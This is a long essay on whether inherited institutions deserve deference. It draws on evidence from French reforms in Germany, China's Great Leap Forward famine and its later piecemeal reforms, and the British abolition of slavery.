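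An institution's survival is poor evidence of its merit, because while some institutions last because they work well for nearly everybody, others last because the people who benefit from them can punish anyone who tries to change them. Acemoglu and colleagues write that guild restrictions in Cologne and Aachen considerably delayed the use of new spinning and weaving machines. The guilds had the power to prevent a fair test against the new methods, so their survival didn't show that they worked better. Some historians defend the guilds as efficient, so even this case is open to argument. Burke's bank of experience is only as sound as the process by which people discard bad customs, and that process works badly when those who suffer from a custom have no say in it.

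Burke could reply that his conservatism allows people to correct obvious abuses. But whether an abuse is obvious depends on what people already believe about right and wrong. Burke wrote with approval that the English think "no discoveries are to be made, in morality". If that were true, an inherited moral code would need only small repairs. But if people can still make moral discoveries, some institutions that look harmless to nearly everyone may be terrible, and a society that changes only what it already recognises as an abuse will take a long time to find out.

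### French rule as a test

These arguments are hard to test in France because war and terror came at the same time as the reforms. Germany offers a somewhat better comparison because the French ruled only parts of it. French armies conquered the land west of the Rhine in the 1790s, and Napoleon later set up satellite states further east. The French introduced a civil code and equality before the law, abolished guilds and attacked feudal landholding.

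Acemoglu and colleagues treated this as a natural experiment. The French had invaded for military and ideological reasons, they argued, and had not picked places that were likely to grow. They compared 19 German territories, of which the French had ruled eight for between 3 and 19 years. Since there were no good figures for income, they used urbanisation, the percentage of people living in towns of more than 5,000. Their basic equation, slightly simplified, was

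$$u_{jt} = d_t + \delta_j + \alpha_t\, i_j + \varepsilon_{jt}$$

Here *u* is the urbanisation of territory *j* at date *t*, and *i* is the number of years of French rule. The term *d* covers changes common to all the territories, *δ* covers the lasting characteristics of each one, and *ε* is whatever remains unexplained. The important term is *α*, the extra urbanisation since 1700 associated with each year of French rule.

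In their main comparison, of territories west of the river Elbe, *α* was slightly negative in 1850, 0.40 in 1875 and 0.63 in 1900. A territory that the French had ruled for 19 years was therefore about 12 percentage points more urban in 1900 than it would otherwise have been, a large effect when the average for these territories was about 40 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues explain the delay by arguing that the reforms mattered most once industrialisation gave people new businesses to start. They also found that areas with longer French rule had larger shares of industrial workers later in the century.

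In an earlier version of the study, Acemoglu and colleagues (2009) found no support for the view that evolved institutions are inherently better than designed ones. They were more cautious about claiming benefits, because the positive effect was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. They added that even real growth would not prove that the conquest had made people better off, given the suffering it caused.

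Events after Napoleon's defeat in 1815 followed the French pattern. In the Rhineland, which mostly went to Prussia, people who had risen under the new laws fought successfully to keep them. In Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel, the old dynasties returned and reversed most of the reforms. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the French reforms may have worked because they were so radical, changing many things at once and breaking the power of the elites who would otherwise have undone them. They admit they have no evidence for this explanation, which is nearly the opposite of Burke's advice.

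### The objection about dates and coal

Kopsidis and Bromley (2015), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, reject the whole account. Acemoglu and colleagues had also built an index of the average number of years that four reforms had been in force. By 1850 it averaged 32 in the territories the French had ruled and 16 in the other western territories. Kopsidis and Bromley say that 31 of the 57 dates they checked were wrong. In Westphalia, for example, the original index treated equality before the law as lapsing from 1815 to 1900, although Prussia never restored the old legal order there. They also removed the abolition of serfdom from the index, because serfdom had practically disappeared from the area before the French came. With their dates, the index averages 33 in the French-ruled territories, 28.5 in the other western ones and 32 east of the Elbe.

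If they are right, most of the contrast disappears. Prussia had begun its own sweeping reforms in 1807, and several southern states followed within about two decades. Kopsidis and Bromley add that only about 5 per cent of the German population lived under French rule for more than six years. Napoleon even helped preserve feudal dues in some places to win the nobility's support. They doubt that such short-lived laws could have made towns grow half a century later. They also say the model would have worked just as well if the reforms had been three new public holidays.

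Kopsidis and Bromley attribute industrial growth to coal. Industry grew where there were thick seams, and miners could reach the deeper ones only after 1830, with English technical help. In their figures, each additional million tonnes of coal went with a rise in urbanisation of about 0.7 percentage points. Acemoglu and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection by leaving out the Ruhr coalfield, which hardly changed their result. But the Rhineland, where French rule lasted longest, also became a major coal producer. Kopsidis and Bromley's model has weaknesses too, since it relies on the same 19 territories and cannot easily separate the effect of coal from that of everything else that changed there.

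There may be too few territories for the statistics to settle the matter. In *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, Edwards (2021) recalculated the uncertainty in the original estimates using a method better suited to small samples. The plausible effect of each year of French rule on urbanisation in 1900 ranged from −1.73 to 2.18 percentage points. Over 19 years, that amounts to between 33 points less urban and 41 points more, a range too wide to show whether French rule raised or lowered urbanisation.

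Edwards then turned to 447 Prussian counties, of which the French had ruled 238. He used five measures of prosperity, including teachers' incomes, labourers' wages and the share of people working outside farming. The counties under French rule were richer, but most were in the west, which had been ahead of the east before the French arrived. Around 1800, about 10 per cent of western Prussians worked in manufacturing, compared with 4 per cent in the east. Once Edwards allowed for such regional differences, he found no evidence that French rule had helped. Eight of his ten main estimates were negative, and some were large enough to matter.

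This gives Burke only modest support. The French and the Prussian reformers both abolished old institutions by decree, and Germany became one of the great industrial economies of the century, so sudden reform was evidently compatible with prosperity. But Burke and Cohen wanted to protect more than prosperity. Town sizes and labourers' wages do not capture losses such as the closure of the University of Cologne, which dated from 1388. The French closed it in 1798, and the city had no university again until 1919.

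## The Great Leap Forward and China's reforms after 1978

In 1958 the Chinese Communist Party launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise within a few years a country where about four in five people worked on the land. It ended in the deadliest famine in history. Twenty years later the same party still wanted a rich and powerful country, but it let households and local officials try out changes one at a time, and the economy grew very quickly for decades. Much else had changed by then, including China's relations with the West, so the comparison between the two periods is imperfect, but it is still better than comparing two different countries.

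### Grain, steel and the communes

Late in 1957 Mao Zedong, chairman of the Chinese Communist Party, announced that China would overtake Britain in steel within fifteen years. In 1958 the party set out to double steel output to 10.7 million tonnes. The big mills could not manage this alone, so tens of millions of people built small furnaces and melted down scrap, tools and cooking pots. Much of the metal was too poor to use, but it still counted towards the target. Soviet planners had similar trouble. *We can work it out* (Alexander, 2024) describes Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, complaining in 1957 that sofas were getting bigger and chandeliers dangerously heavy because planners judged success by the quantity of raw materials used.

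In the countryside, officials merged some 740,000 farming cooperatives into about 26,000 communes. Each commune controlled its members' land, tools, working hours and grain. Officials took over private plots, banned private trade and private grain stores, replaced home cooking with communal canteens, and stopped peasants from moving away. Rural families had always had ways to get through a bad harvest, such as hidden grain, a vegetable patch, a trip to market or a relative in the next county. None of these added to the output of grain or steel, and families lost nearly all of them within about a year.

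Local officials competed to report record harvests, and those who reported poor ones risked being denounced. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, which it later revised to 200 million. Leaders believed they had more grain than they could use, so they reduced the area sown with it and moved farm workers into steelmaking and construction. An, Li and Yang, in *China's Great Leap Forward or Backward*, blame a systemic failure of central planning. They argue that planners, expecting collective farming to raise yields, moved resources into industry and took so much grain that peasants were too hungry to work properly.

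The state's share of the harvest was nearly 60 per cent larger in 1959 than in 1957, although grain production per person fell by about 15 per cent in 1959. The canteens, which had served generous meals, suddenly ran out of food, and deaths peaked in early 1960. The government began to respond systematically only that summer, when it sent workers back to their villages and let families cook for themselves again. In 1961 it ended the famine by sending grain to the countryside, using up 30 million tonnes of reserves and importing more.

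Estimates of the deaths range from 16.5 million, by the demographer Ansley Coale in 1981, to 45 million, by the historian Frank Dikötter in 2010. Judith Banister estimated 30 million in 1987. Researchers disagree about how many deaths went unrecorded and how many people would have died in those years anyway.

Grain was one of the party's main targets, so the planners had not omitted food the way the German foresters omitted grazing. But they tracked the grain that officials reported and delivered, and knew much less about what peasants ate.

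### Why the most productive regions suffered more

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, examined whether the countryside had enough food, using production figures that the government corrected after Mao's death. After the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, rural people kept enough grain for an average of about 2,330 calories a day each. The researchers put the average need at about 800 calories to stay alive, and 1,870 for heavy work and healthy children. Eight hundred calories seems too little for people who had to live on it for months, but the average supply exceeded even the higher figure. To bring the average down to 800, the state would have had to take 73 per cent of the harvest, three to four times the recorded share. Some rural people must therefore have had far less food than others.

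They then compared 19 provinces. Officials had inflated their harvest reports during the Leap, so the researchers estimated each province's harvest from its weather, soil, land area and rural population, based on how these related to production in other years. Provinces that grew more grain per person had higher death rates than the rest during the famine, though their death rates were about the same in normal years. During the famine, a province one standard deviation more productive than another (roughly, a typical difference between provinces) had a death rate about half a standard deviation higher.

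Officials might have falsified the death figures too, so the researchers also used the 1990 census to count the surviving farm population by year of birth in 511 counties. A severe famine kills infants and prevents births, so it leaves fewer survivors from those years. Counties with better conditions for growing grain had fewer survivors born in the famine years than their populations would suggest, even among counties in the same province.

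Meng and colleagues explain this pattern by how the state set grain quotas. Officials fixed each region's quota early in the year, using harvests from two or more years before, because checking a harvest often took over a year. They aimed to take whatever a region produced beyond its need for food and seed, so productive regions gave up a larger share. The researchers give an example in which two rural regions and a city each need 100 tonnes of grain. The harvest is normal in four years out of five and 20 per cent lower in the fifth. The planners want all three places to have the same amount on average, and they never adjust a quota after the harvest.

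| Tonnes of grain | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 |
| Average harvest, which sets the quota | 240 | 163 |
| Quota | 106 | 29 |
| Left after a normal harvest | 144 | 141 |
| Poor harvest | 200 | 136 |
| Left after a poor harvest | 94 | 107 |

In a poor year the people of region A starve, although they grew far more grain than region B. The city still receives its usual 134 tonnes. If officials had waited for the harvest and divided it equally, each place would have had 112 tonnes and nobody would have starved.

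To test this explanation, the researchers estimated the harvest that planners would have expected in each province and subtracted the actual one. Death rates were higher where the shortfall was larger. In their model, quotas that followed the actual harvest would have kept mortality close to normal, and the inflexible quotas account for 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths. That leaves more than half to other causes, including the zeal of some provincial leaders. James Kung and Shuo Chen, whom the researchers cite, attribute about 16 per cent of the deaths to political radicalism, which led officials to take more grain.

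The productive provinces had, if anything, pursued the Leap less zealously than others, judging by measures such as canteen use and the size of political purges. Zeal also explained very little of the difference in death rates between provinces. Comparing provinces cannot reveal harm that the Leap did to all of them equally, such as a general fall in harvests, so these findings don't show that the Leap was harmless.

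The planners also had a sensible reason for fixed quotas. Local leaders had often underreported their grain to keep more of it, and a quota that didn't depend on their reports gave them less reason to lie. In 1957 Mao had warned party members against repeating "Stalin's mistake" of taking too much from the peasants.

### Popper on large plans

The philosopher Karl Popper had described much of this danger in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He distinguished utopian social engineering, in which planners remodel a whole society according to a blueprint, from piecemeal social engineering, in which reformers change one institution at a time, for example by introducing a new kind of health insurance or a new court. He wanted reformers to look for the most urgent evils, such as poverty and war, because people can agree about misery much more easily than about perfect happiness.

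Popper's main argument was that governments learn from mistakes more easily when they change one institution at a time, because if things get worse, people have a fair idea of what to blame and can undo it. If a government changes twenty institutions at once, nobody can easily tell which change did the damage. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought that utopian planners would have to improvise as unexpected results piled up, and would end up trying to mould people to fit the new society.

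Popper also argued that large plans give rulers a reason to silence critics. Rebuilding a society takes a long time and inconveniences many people, who complain. Rulers who listened to every complaint would never finish, so they learn to ignore or punish complaints, including those that would have shown them the plan was failing. If they believe a perfect society is coming, they may also accept suffering as necessary to reach it.

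The famine is consistent with both arguments. Between 1958 and 1960 the party changed farm sizes, land ownership, how people ate, what work they did and how closely they planted crops. When harvests fell, officials could blame the weather, hoarding peasants or lazy local leaders. Even with decades of data, economists still disagree about how much of the fall was caused by bad weather, lost workers, poor incentives and hunger itself.

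China's leaders had also silenced people who could have warned them. A political purge in 1957 removed many of the statisticians who might have estimated the harvest. Mao cut the meetings of the party's top committee from two a week to six a year. At a meeting in Lushan in July 1959, the defence minister Peng Dehuai raised the possibility of famine. Mao had him dismissed and began a new campaign against doubters. The autumn's grain collection had not yet started, and Meng and colleagues think collecting less grain could have saved many lives.

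But the size of the plan is only part of the explanation. The government had an inflexible quota system before the Leap and kept it afterwards. It cut the state's share of production from a peak of almost 30 per cent to about 10 per cent by 1965, stopped the most extreme policies and imported grain. China had no more famines. These modest changes made a very dangerous system much safer, which supports Popper's preference for piecemeal reform but also suggests that a single badly designed institution can cause millions of deaths.

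Popper's two arguments also need separating, because a government can allow criticism without reforming anything quickly. India had elections and a fairly free press after it became independent in 1947, and it never had a famine on the scale of China's. Yet in 1989 the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen pointed out that India's ordinary death rate was much higher than China's, and calculated that the difference amounted to more deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had caused. Newspapers report sudden mass starvation, but they had been much less effective against ordinary hunger and disease.

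It can also be hard to tell which plans are utopian. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal when he wrote the book, though he later became a firm opponent of Soviet communism. All four of Scott's conditions for disaster were present in China in 1958, and they may be a more reliable sign of danger than the size of the plan.

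### Household contracts and local trials

In Anhui, a poor province that had suffered badly in the famine, officials let many households farm their own plots under contract in 1961. Mao condemned this the next year, and officials stopped it. After he died in 1976, drought threatened Anhui again, and people there remembered what had happened under collective farming. In late 1978, eighteen households in the village of Xiaogang secretly divided up the collective's land. They agreed that if the authorities imprisoned anyone for it, the others would bring up that person's children. This time provincial leaders protected the experiment. Other poor areas copied it, and by the end of 1983 nearly every rural household in China farmed under contract.

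The land still belonged to the collective. Each household delivered a fixed quota and kept or sold everything else it grew. Suppose that thirty households had previously shared their harvest equally. A family that worked harder and grew an extra 30 kilograms of rice received only one of them. Under a contract it kept all 30. The economist Justin Yifu Lin later attributed almost half of the growth in crop output between 1978 and 1984 to the change. (The state had also started paying farmers more for their grain.)

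Peasants in Anhui tried much the same form of household farming in 1961 and 1978. Mao ended the first trial in 1962 even though it was helping, whereas officials let the second continue and then copied it. Ma, an economist at the University of Nottingham's campus in Ningbo, argues that ordinary people's enterprise drove China's growth and that Deng Xiaoping, the country's leader after 1978, mainly permitted it. A national plan for household farming might have worked just as well, but nobody in Beijing was proposing one, and the party's rules at first forbade the practice.

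Officials also tested foreign investment and freer markets in four small coastal zones, beginning in 1980. If the zone at Shenzhen had failed, the rest of China would have lost very little. *Lessons from China's economic reform*, a World Bank paper, lists the success of gradual and partial reform as one of its six lessons.

According to The National Interest's *Popper's Return Engagement*, three Chinese scholars declared at a conference in Wuhan in 1987 that China's leaders had given up utopian social engineering for the piecemeal kind. The scholars tactfully left out what Popper had said about closed societies. The party still punished people who challenged its rule, and in 1989 it sent the army against protesters in Beijing. Officials learned from harvests, prices and the results of local trials, which they could observe without allowing free elections or a free press.

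Alexander objects that Popper offered a false choice between fixing single problems and rebuilding everything, because some problems are so entangled that reformers have to think about them together. He compares society to a hilly landscape in which height represents how well things are going. A reformer who accepts only upward steps will climb the nearest hill and stop there, even if there is a much higher one across the valley. MacAskill has similar doubts about piecemeal reform.

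Local trials provide a partial answer. A government can let one city try a very different combination of rules while the rest of the country keeps its existing ones. If the city does well, other places can adopt its rules without having to guess at the results. This works for farm contracts and investment laws, but a new army or currency is harder to test in one county.

### Two prices for the same steel

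A government that frees prices overnight angers people who have been buying at low official prices. China avoided much of this anger by running two systems at once. Factories and farms still had to deliver their quotas at the old prices, and buyers kept their rations, but producers could sell anything beyond the quota on the market. In Guangzhou in January 1986, a tonne of steel rod cost about 750 yuan under the plan and 1,750 on the market.

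Suppose a steel mill has to deliver 100 tonnes to a tool factory at 750 yuan a tonne. The mill could produce another 20 tonnes for 1,500 yuan each, and each tonne would be worth 1,900 yuan to a bicycle workshop. If the workshop buys them at 1,750, the mill gains 250 yuan a tonne and the workshop gains 150, for a total of 8,000 yuan, and the tool factory still gets its steel at 750. If the government had instead freed the price of all the steel at once, the tool factory would have had to pay 100,000 yuan more for the same 100 tonnes. That is over twelve times the gain from the extra steel, so its managers would have had a strong reason to oppose the reform.

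The old rations need not keep steel in poor uses either. Suppose the tool factory's least valuable tonne brings in only 1,000 yuan, for a profit of 250. If the rules allow resale, the factory can sell that tonne for 1,750 instead and make a profit of 1,000. The steel goes to someone who values it more, and the factory still benefits from its old ration.

Lau, Qian and Roland use a model in *Reform without Losers* to show that a two-track system can make an economy efficient without leaving anyone worse off. The old quotas and rations compensate people who would otherwise lose from reform, so the government doesn't have to pay them in cash. This works only if the government enforces the plan. If the mill can ignore its quota and sell all its steel at 1,750, the tool factory is left worse off.

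Many officials and managers with access to goods at low plan prices got rich by reselling them, and anger at this profiteering contributed to the protests of 1989. *Dual track reforms* (Che and Facchini, 2007) models an economy in which the government starts with incomplete control, and finds that trading between the plan and market tracks could then waste resources or hurt some groups. The government also had to end the plan track eventually. *The Effects of Reforming the Chinese Dual-Track Price System* finds that when households differ, raising plan prices and shrinking rations hurts state employees and benefits others. Well over 20 million workers lost jobs in state firms around the turn of the century. A reform that harms nobody at first may only postpone some of the losses, though by then China was much richer and could afford to compensate people.

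### What the pursuit of growth cost

China's economy grew by about 9 per cent a year in the last 22 years of the twentieth century, and output per person more than quadrupled, according to Yingyi Qian (2002). Xu (2011), in *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development*, puts the rise over a longer period at almost eightfold and describes the reduction in poverty as unparalleled in history. The World Bank later estimated that close to 800 million people had risen above its poverty line of $1.90 a day in about four decades. Mao's government deserves some of the credit, since it had taught most people to read and, apart from the famine years, greatly improved their health.

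Growth was a clear national priority, and the government neglected much else, including rural medical care. Villages had paid for basic care through their collectives. When households took over the farming, most of these schemes collapsed, even as farm output rose quickly. The share of villages with a scheme fell from about 90 per cent in the late 1970s to about 5 per cent by the mid-1980s. The government did not begin to build a national replacement until 2003, so most villages went without this protection for about twenty years.

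Factories and power stations burned huge amounts of coal, and the air in many northern cities became dangerous to breathe. Local officials had little reason to close a polluting plant that provided jobs and revenue. The economists Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that provincial leaders were more likely to win promotion if their economies had grown quickly. Victor Shih and colleagues disputed this in 2012, at least for the party's senior ranks, where they found that connections affected promotion but growth did not. Many officials still behaved as if growth counted, and some reported growth that had not happened. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning admitted that officials in the province had falsified economic figures for several years. The false figures did not cause starvation, because Beijing no longer used such figures to decide how much grain to take from peasants.

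The party also applied the methods of the Leap to population. Its leaders wanted to quadruple output by 2000 and hold the population to 1.2 billion, because fewer people would mean more income for each. In 1980 they called on couples throughout the country to have only one child, and officials enforced birth quotas with fines, forced abortions and sterilisations. In 1983 alone doctors sterilised about 20 million people. In 1985 the government allowed a trial in Yicheng, a county in Shanxi province, where couples could have two children if they married late and waited between births. Yicheng's population grew more slowly than China's, but the government kept its national limits for another thirty years.

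## The British abolition of slavery and whether it had to happen

Slavery is the hardest case for anyone who wants to defer to inherited practices. It was far older than the guilds and abbeys that the French revolutionaries abolished, and most large societies had practised it in some form. It was also profitable. In 1805–06 Britain's colonies, which ran on slave labour, grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Yet between 1787 and 1838 a movement with one moral aim ended the British slave trade, and then slavery itself in most of the empire.

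The movement's target was narrow, but it was a prohibition. Unlike a target for timber or steel, it did not require anyone to set a quantity to produce or to take land and labour from other uses to increase output. In that respect the campaign was closer to Popper's piecemeal reform than to the Great Leap Forward, although it overturned a practice thousands of years old.

### The campaign from 1787 to 1838

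In May 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, met in a London printing shop and formed a committee to end the slave trade. Most abolitionists did not at first campaign against slavery itself, because they expected it to decline once planters could no longer buy captives from Africa. Thomas Clarkson toured the ports collecting evidence. Campaigners circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* showing 454 people packed into its hold. In 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions against the trade.

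Parliament took twenty years to ban the slave trade. The House of Commons rejected a ban in 1791 by 163 votes to 88. In 1792 it voted to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords shelved the plan. War with France and a huge slave revolt in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, frightened off many supporters. Parliament finally banned part of the trade in 1806 and the rest in 1807.

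Slavery ended through political struggle rather than dying out on its own. Campaigners asked for a register of slaves to prevent smuggling, then for milder treatment, and from 1823 for gradual emancipation, while planters obstructed them at each step. At Christmas 1831 tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica revolted, and the colonial authorities killed or executed more than 500 of them. In 1832 Parliament gave the vote to much of the middle class, where abolitionists were strong, and a year later the new House of Commons passed an emancipation act, which left out India, among other places. Children under six became free on 1 August 1834, but everyone older had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", mostly without pay, for up to six years. After another campaign, apprenticeship ended early, on 1 August 1838.

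The government paid the owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of its annual spending. That came to roughly £25 for each of some 800,000 enslaved people, who received nothing.

### What Britain gave up

*Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) describes the British campaign against the slave trade as the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. After 1807 the Royal Navy patrolled the African coast for slave ships, and British diplomats bribed and threatened other governments into giving up the trade. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, mostly from disease, and that it cost Britain 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Norway, the most generous donor of development aid in the late 20th century, gave about 1 per cent of its national income.

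| Source of loss | Share of national income, yearly average (%) |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| The slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55 |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |
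| Total | 1.78 |

(The items actually add up to 1.95. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the supplies to slave traders.)

The patrols, the diplomacy and the compensation account for only 0.14 of the 1.78. Most of the rest is business that Britain would supposedly have done if it had kept trading in slaves, so it depends on a guess. It is also odd to count forgone profits from wrongdoing as a loss. But Britons did give up the money, and some evidence supports the guess. In the 35 years after 1807, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25 per cent, while rivals who still imported slaves more than tripled theirs.

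Kaufmann and Pape trace this willingness to pay to Protestants outside the Church of England, who saw slavery as part of a national corruption that God would punish. These Dissenters were never a majority, but at several moments they held the balance of power between the main parties and could demand concessions. Gwee and Tan studied parliamentary votes on ending the naval patrols and found that members supported the patrols mainly for ideological reasons, according to *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. But the commitment had limits. In 1846 Parliament stopped protecting sugar grown by free workers, and British shoppers went back to buying sugar grown by slaves in Cuba and Brazil.

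The movement's target also left things out. In the interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown says that none of the abolitionists really asked enslaved people what they wanted for themselves, and that nearly all expected them to keep working much as before. The act of 1833 gave them no land. Planters who lost workers shipped in labourers from India under harsh contracts, and later in the century European governments cited the fight against slavery as a reason to colonise Africa. These are real harms of a narrow target, but none of them is a reason to have kept slavery. Giving the freed people land would have been compatible with abolition, much as the foresters could have added grazing rights to their plans for timber.

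### Burke's code and Dundas's amendment

Edmund Burke hated the slave trade but proposed to end it slowly. In 1780, seven years before the London committee met, he drafted the *Sketch of the Negro Code*, and in April 1792 he sent it to Henry Dundas, the home secretary. The code would have limited ships to one adult captive for every ton and a half of capacity, and paid a bounty to captains who lost no more than one captive in thirty. In the West Indies, each island's attorney general would have acted as "Protector of Negroes", and inspectors would have reported on every plantation twice a year. Owners would have been barred from selling a husband and wife separately. The code also treated enslaved people as wards who had to earn their freedom. It would have allowed a clergyman to have them beaten for adultery, and an owner to give extra work to a man who refused to marry.

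Burke admitted that if the slave trade were considered on its own, abolishing it outright would be best. But he thought that as long as slavery continued, planters would find some way to buy people, and that smugglers would obey no rules. He doubted that planters would treat their slaves better just because they could not replace them. He also believed that slavery had crippled the minds of enslaved people, and that they needed preparation before they could use freedom safely. He worried about how to end slavery, but did not claim that it held any hidden wisdom, as he had for other old institutions.

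Burke was right to doubt the planters, since the ban of 1807 did little to improve the treatment of slaves, as Kaufmann and Pape note. But his own plan had much the same weakness as the islands' laws protecting slaves, which he dismissed as "arrant trifling" because they contained no means of enforcement. His plan relied on officials to enforce it, but they would have lived among slave owners and in many cases owned slaves themselves. In 1823 the government sent the colonies instructions for milder treatment that resembled Burke's code, and the planters largely ignored them.

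In *Edmund Burke's Negro Code*, Smith finds Burke's position puzzling, because in 1788 Burke had spoken strongly for ending the trade at once. Perhaps Burke thought immediate abolition lacked the votes. A week before Burke sent the code, Dundas had persuaded the Commons to insert the word "gradually" into a motion for abolition, and the amended motion passed by 230 votes to 85. Dundas proposed to end the trade in 1800. Members chose 1796 instead, but the Lords took no action.

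Historians still argue about whether Dundas rescued abolition or sabotaged it. The Henry Dundas Committee for Public Education on Historic Scotland, which defends his reputation, credits him in *Henry Dundas and Abolition* (2021) with the first vote for abolition in Parliament's history. Immediate abolition had lost heavily the year before, so he may well have found the only wording that could pass. But the vote did not end the trade. In 1796, when the trade was supposed to stop, a new bill to abolish it failed by four votes.

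### Heyrick's case for doing it at once

In 1824 Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker from Leicester, attacked the leaders of her own movement in a pamphlet, *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition*. She argued that gradual emancipation suited slave owners perfectly, because people act on a wrong when it first horrifies them, and if they agree to tolerate it for a year, they get used to it and will tolerate it indefinitely. Gradual plans would also have left enslaved people to die as slaves and freed only their children.

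Gradualists often compared immediate emancipation to giving a banquet to a starving man or dragging a prisoner from a dark cell into bright sunlight. Heyrick replied that nobody would rescue a person gradually from the jaws of a shark. When people warned that the movement would lose everything by asking for too much, she argued that moderation gained nothing because gradual plans made planters just as furious. She thought slavery would collapse if one Briton in ten stopped buying West Indian sugar. She also wrote that if Parliament meant to compensate anybody, it should start with the slaves, for their years of unpaid work.

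Some of this was too hopeful. Boycotts did not end slavery, and Heyrick was wrong to think that planters would earn more from free workers, but she was right that the movement could ask for more. In 1830 a women's society in Birmingham threatened to stop its donations unless the national society dropped the words "gradual abolition" from its name, and the men gave way. Three years later Parliament passed a compromise between immediate and gradual abolition. The act set a fixed date for freedom, after a few years of forced labour, and paid the owners a great deal of money.

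### What delay cost and what haste risked

British ships carried about half of the 771,000 captives who reached the Americas in the 1790s, or some 40,000 a year. If Parliament had kept to the 1796 date, they would have carried around 440,000 fewer before the 1807 ban. Slavers from other countries would have taken many of these people instead. After 1807 the whole trade averaged about 525,000 captives a decade, roughly a third fewer than in the 1790s. If an earlier ban had had the same effect, about 270,000 fewer people would have lost their freedom during the eleven years of delay.

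The effect of delay in ending slavery itself is easier to calculate. Nearly 800,000 people were enslaved in the British colonies, so the fourteen years between Heyrick's pamphlet and full emancipation amounted to more than ten million person-years of bondage.

Planters had predicted that sudden freedom would lead to massacres. Heyrick pointed to Saint-Domingue, where, she said, half a million people had gone from slavery to freedom, many of them overnight, and kept working as quietly as before. Her account was selective. Haiti's early rulers forced many people to stay on the plantations, and in 1804 the new government killed most of the French who remained. But that massacre came after Napoleon had sent an army that threatened to restore slavery, so it is at least as good an argument against trying to reverse emancipation as against granting it.

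Antigua is a better test. Its planters skipped apprenticeship and freed everyone on the first day of emancipation in 1834, and no revolt followed. They could do this because they owned nearly all the land, so freed people had to keep working for them. In Jamaica, which had more spare land, sugar production roughly halved after 1838. Many of the workers who left the plantations were growing food for their own families, but anyone who counted only sugar would call the result a failure.

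A more serious risk was that the owners would fight. In the United States slaveholders went to war in 1861, and at least 620,000 soldiers died. British planters were much weaker, because they were few and relied on British troops to protect them from the people they enslaved. The £20 million also gave the owners a reason to accept abolition. The old rations of steel in China did the same for the likely losers from reform there, although the slave owners had no just claim to what they were losing.

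### Would slavery have ended anyway?

Abolition did enormous good even if it was bound to happen eventually. Suppose that without the campaign, slavery in the British colonies would have lasted until 1888, when Brazil became the last country in the Americas to abolish it. If the enslaved population had stayed at 800,000, the campaigners would still have spared people about 40 million years of slavery. Whether abolition was inevitable matters more to those who want to know whether moral values can take very different paths over the long run.

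In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill used abolition as a leading example of a moral change that might not have happened. In a remark quoted in Just Impact's *Reclaiming Moral Capital*, he said that abolition was, "at least arguably", significantly contingent. Most of his evidence comes from Brown's book *Moral Capital* (2006).

Brown distinguishes holding a value from acting on it. Plenty of Britons thought slavery was wrong long before 1787 but did nothing about it, much as people today may feel uneasy about eating meat and eat it anyway. Almost everybody with power in the empire benefited from silence. Brown thinks the American Revolution changed this. American patriots blamed British merchants for the slave trade, and Britons mocked slave owners who demanded liberty. Once each side used slavery to shame the other, opposing it became a way to prove one's virtue. Brown also doubts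 that London could have interfered with slavery in the American colonies if they had stayed in the empire, given how the colonists reacted to an act that lowered the duty on tea.

The best-known rival account is economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the Trinidadian historian Eric Williams argued that the sugar colonies were in decline and that British industry no longer needed them. But British ships' share of the slave trade was rising before 1807, and sugar production had just reached a record. Kaufmann and Pape call the idea of decline discredited. Brown is more cautious. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said that some colonies, such as Barbados, had become less profitable by the 1830s, and that historians need to look again at the connections between abolition and the Industrial Revolution.

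Brown disputes another version of the argument, that machines and skilled work would eventually have made slavery useless. He says he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had stopped paying. Besides making slaves grow crops, owners used them as soldiers, clerks and servants, and exploited them sexually, and all of these uses could continue in an economy with machines.

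Brown also rejects the idea that people grow more humane as they grow richer, because the richest countries in 18th-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery. He suspects that the campaign itself produced some of the humane feeling. For example, the movement for women's rights and opponents of flogging in the navy both learned from it. He finds a political explanation more plausible: as more people gained the vote, power shifted towards those who were rich enough to take part in politics but not rich enough to own slaves, and who resented those who did.

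Historians who emphasise revolution would also credit the enslaved people themselves. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* criticises MacAskill for crediting moral change and saying little about revolts, war and the buying-off of owners. The criticism is fair, but it does not show that abolition was inevitable, because nearly all slave revolts before Haiti's failed.

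HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) reports that almost all recent scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. Brown has given different answers about how unlikely it was. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the 19th century were "very unlikely". In the other interview he said that they were not a natural part of modernisation, but that he was not calling them unlikely or highly contingent.

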